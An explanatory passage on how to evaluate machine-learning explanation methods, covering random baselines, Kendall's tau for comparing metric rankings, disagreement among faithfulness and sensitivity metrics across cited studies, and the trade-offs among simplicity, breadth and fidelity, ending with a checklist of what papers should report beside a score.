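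Scoring a random model or explanation shows what score is possible without any information. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) used LIME to explain one prediction of a decision tree whose rules they knew. With the original features, the R² between LIME's linear model and the tree was 0.13. When they overwrote three randomly chosen features with −10, a value outside the normal range, the R² rose to 0.39, but the explanation got worse. In the example they show, the tree relied on one of the overwritten features, and LIME's explanation was wrong about which features counted for or against the prediction.

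Each dataset needs its own random baseline. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose a metric called monotonicity, the rank correlation between each feature's importance and how uncertain the prediction becomes without that feature. On a formula with a known structure, random importances scored 0.12 and three real methods scored 0.59 to 0.99. They reported no random baseline for a news article. The method that had scored 0.99 on the formula scored 0.00 on the article, which is what random importances would get on average. But beating a random baseline shows only that a score responds to some information, which may not be the information its name suggests. A high score for a random-weight network can also be correct, if the network's features do follow single words.

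How well people perform a task is the most direct evidence of their understanding, as in the experiments where participants predicted a model's output. The results apply only to the readers and task tested, and they can't show whether an explanation is true of the model unless the task has a correct answer that depends on the model. Ratings of explanations are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues' three raters agreed well with each other, but they mostly gave scores from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, so their ratings separated explanation methods less clearly than the automatic measures did.

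### Kendall's tau

Comparing rankings requires a measure of how far they agree. Kendall's tau takes every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one metric ranks methods A to E as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them as 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Five methods form ten pairs. The metrics put A and B in opposite orders, and likewise D and E, but order the other eight pairs the same way, so Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

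When two metrics each rank five methods, a Kendall's tau of 0.6 between the rankings is weak evidence that the metrics agree. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 14 agree with a given order at least this well, so two unrelated metrics would reach 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. With three methods, they would produce identical rankings one time in six.

Tau also gives both disagreements the same weight, although only the one between A and B changes the winner. In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) compared rankings of important features and cared most about the top few, so they gave a swap involving rank *k* a penalty of 1/*k*. If *k* is the better of the two ranks, the penalty is 1 for swapping first and second place and 0.25 for swapping fourth and fifth.

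### Metrics compared with one another

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, computed five metrics for explanations on 32 datasets. The black boxes were logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. The explanations came from LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the prediction changes. The metrics were:

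- Faithfulness Estimate, which checks whether altering the more important features changes the prediction more;
- Selectivity, a deletion test that removes the most important features first;
- Average Sensitivity and Max Sensitivity, the average and largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly;
- Complexity, which is higher when importance is spread over more features.

Pereira and colleagues published tables that show how well the metrics agree, although they did not calculate the agreement itself. They sorted the models into ten bands by predictive performance. The table below gives each metric's most common ranking of the three methods, from best to worst, for inputs that all three models classified correctly.

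| Metric | Most common order | Bands with this order | Tau with Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | Ablation, SHAP, LIME | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Selectivity | Ablation, LIME, SHAP | 7 of 10 | 0.33 |
| Average Sensitivity | Ablation, LIME, SHAP | 5 of 10 | 0.33 |
| | LIME, Ablation, SHAP | 5 of 10 | −0.33 |
| Max Sensitivity | LIME, Ablation, SHAP | 8 of 10 | −0.33 |
| Complexity | Ablation, LIME, SHAP | 10 of 10 | 0.33 |

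LIME is last on Faithfulness Estimate and first on Max Sensitivity. The two metrics measure different properties, so these results are compatible. An explanation that never changed would be perfectly robust and could still be wrong. The metrics in the first two rows are both supposed to measure faithfulness, so their disagreement is more troubling. They rank Kernel SHAP and LIME in opposite orders in eight of the ten bands, although the differences in Selectivity are often only about 0.01.

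Feature Ablation's lead also needs careful interpretation. It averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on Faithfulness Estimate, and Pereira and colleagues suggest that this is because the method and the metric use similar logic. Both alter features and record the change in the prediction. They consider Selectivity a fairer way to compare Feature Ablation with the other methods. Feature Ablation also ranks first on Selectivity, but that metric works by removing features too, so the result is not fully independent evidence.

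Scores can also be checked against the limits their formulas imply. Complexity can be at most the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for a dataset with 4 features and 7.5 for one with 1,776. This helps explain why Complexity had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features. Dividing Complexity by its maximum would make datasets easier to compare. Similarly, the largest change in an explanation can't be smaller than the average change, yet in the 90–95% band LIME's mean was 0.172 for Max Sensitivity and 0.181 for Average Sensitivity. The two metrics must have used different random changes or different settings.

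*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found more agreement. It tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on models that read documents, using eight datasets. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately to strongly, and so did several complexity metrics, but the researchers judged Monotonicity and Infidelity unreliable. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input, was the most faithful and interpretable method overall. If the faithfulness metrics also hide parts of the input, some of Occlusion's advantage could come from that overlap, as with Feature Ablation.

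### Known disturbances

When metrics disagree, comparing them can't show which is right. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, therefore tested metrics in situations where they knew roughly how the scores should behave. They added noise to the input images or the weights of image classifiers. If the noise is too small to change the predicted class, a metric should give similar scores and rank explanation methods as it did before. If the noise is large enough to change the class, the scores should get worse.

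They tested ten metrics. The table shows some of the results for three explanation methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each pair has one value for each of the two kinds of noise.

| Metric | Ranks unchanged after small noise | Scores worse after large noise | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping (a deletion test) | 71%, 72% | 57%, 86% | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 34%, 33% | 47%, 55% | 0.48 |
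| Pointing-Game | 90%, 94% | 20%, 3% | 0.54 |
| Complexity | 100%, 100% | 23%, 12% | 0.56 |

If a metric ranked three methods at random, each would keep its rank a third of the time. Faithfulness Correlation did no better than that, so its ranking on these photographs carried almost no repeatable information. Pixel-Flipping, which is supposed to measure the same property, was far more stable.

The results for Complexity are harder to interpret. A good measure of faithfulness should fall when noise disrupts the model, but a wrong prediction need not have a more complicated explanation. Complexity may have scored lower because it correctly did not change in response to a disruption unrelated to what it measures.

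The overall score, which averages four parts, also depends on a definition. One part is the average p-value from a test of whether small noise changed the metric's scores. If the noise only moves scores up and down at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A well-behaved metric would then get about 0.5 on that part and at most about 0.875 overall. Hedström and colleagues report that no metric reached the ideal value of 1, but by this calculation hardly any could. They also stress that the procedure tests reliability and does not establish validity.

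### Simplicity, breadth and fidelity

Even perfectly valid metrics can rank methods differently if good explanations have several qualities. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez draw on psychology and philosophy to argue that people value explanations that are simple and broad, meaning that they apply to many cases. Those fields usually assume that the explanation is true, so explanations in machine learning also need a third quality, fidelity.

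One study tested the idea on a classifier of handwritten digits, using three methods that explain each digit with six typical images. Fidelity is high when the classifier gives those images the right label with little error. Breadth is high when the images differ a lot from each other.

| Method | Diversity (higher means broader) | Error (lower means higher fidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoDash | 11.01 | 0.70 |
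| MMD | 9.59 | 0.30 |
| K-medoids | 8.81 | 0.04 |

The two rankings are exact opposites, with a tau of −1. K-medoids showed only 4s with an open top, so a reader might conclude that the classifier needs an open top to recognise a 4. The other methods included 4s with a closed top. All three methods show the same number of images, so they are equally simple by the measure used here.

The diversity formula also fails when the number of images varies. It adds up the distances between pairs of images and divides by a multiple of the number of images, so the score grows as images are added even if the average distance stays the same. Going from 6 images to 12 would multiply the score by 2.2. Dividing by the number of pairs instead would fix this.

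### One score or several

Researchers disagree about whether a common score is possible. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make the best case that a score needs a stated purpose. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of important features doesn't make one. "Income and debt" could mean that the decision depended on those features, or that they were enough to support it. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight faithfulness metrics in a common form and found that they differ in three choices that more data can't settle: the altered inputs they use, the model responses they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

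Their main case is the notice in which a US lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which assign each factor a share of the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points of risk only when they occur together.

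| Factor | Shapley share | Risk removed by correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries under the first measure, and credit history and use of credit under the second. Even if the notice is meant to help the applicant, the better measure depends on how many factors the applicant can correct. Someone who can correct only one gains more from the second notice (4 points against 3). Someone who corrects both gains more from the first (5.5 points against 4), because correcting either credit history or use of credit gains the same 4 points, and correcting the other adds nothing.

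The case for shared scores is mainly practical. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubt that one benchmark could cover every method, but they argue that the field develops inefficiently without automatic metrics. Metrics can narrow down the explanations before an expensive user study. *XAI-Units* (2025) offers a shared benchmark of unit tests for explanation methods, but notes that existing metrics usually give only a rough indication of how methods compare. A shared score also makes it harder for researchers to look at their results and then choose the purpose that makes a new method look best.

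Researchers dispute why metrics disagree. If the metrics are noisy measures of one quantity, better measurement will make them agree more closely, and a common score makes sense. If they disagree because people hold different values, as Jacobs and Wallach argue about fairness, the disagreement needs open debate instead of a formula. Shanklin and colleagues place faithfulness between these cases. Everyone agrees that an explanation should match the model's behaviour, but what it has to match depends on how it is used. They argue, for example, that a rejection notice should compare the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, because it is supposed to show where the application fell short.

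The evidence favours using common scores to rule out explanations that do no better than random ones, which are useless for almost any purpose. The scores are much less suited to choosing the best of the rest, since the order of LIME and Kernel SHAP differed even between the two faithfulness metrics in Pereira and colleagues' study. A common score would deserve more trust if its rankings predicted how well people did on several different tasks.

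### What to report beside a score

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues ask researchers to publish the exact choices behind a metric together with the reasons for them. Along with the tests above, this suggests that a paper should report:

- the definition the score stands for, the intended reader and the intended use;
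- every threshold and free parameter, with results for several values of each;
- the score of a random or otherwise useless model or explanation on the same data;
- how much the score varies between repeated runs or samples;
- the ranking under at least one metric that works differently, with the tau and the number of methods compared;
- any evidence from people, or a plain statement that there is none.

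If there is room for only one of these tests, the useless baseline is probably the best choice. It usually takes one extra run, and without it a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.9 is good or whether any explanation would get it.
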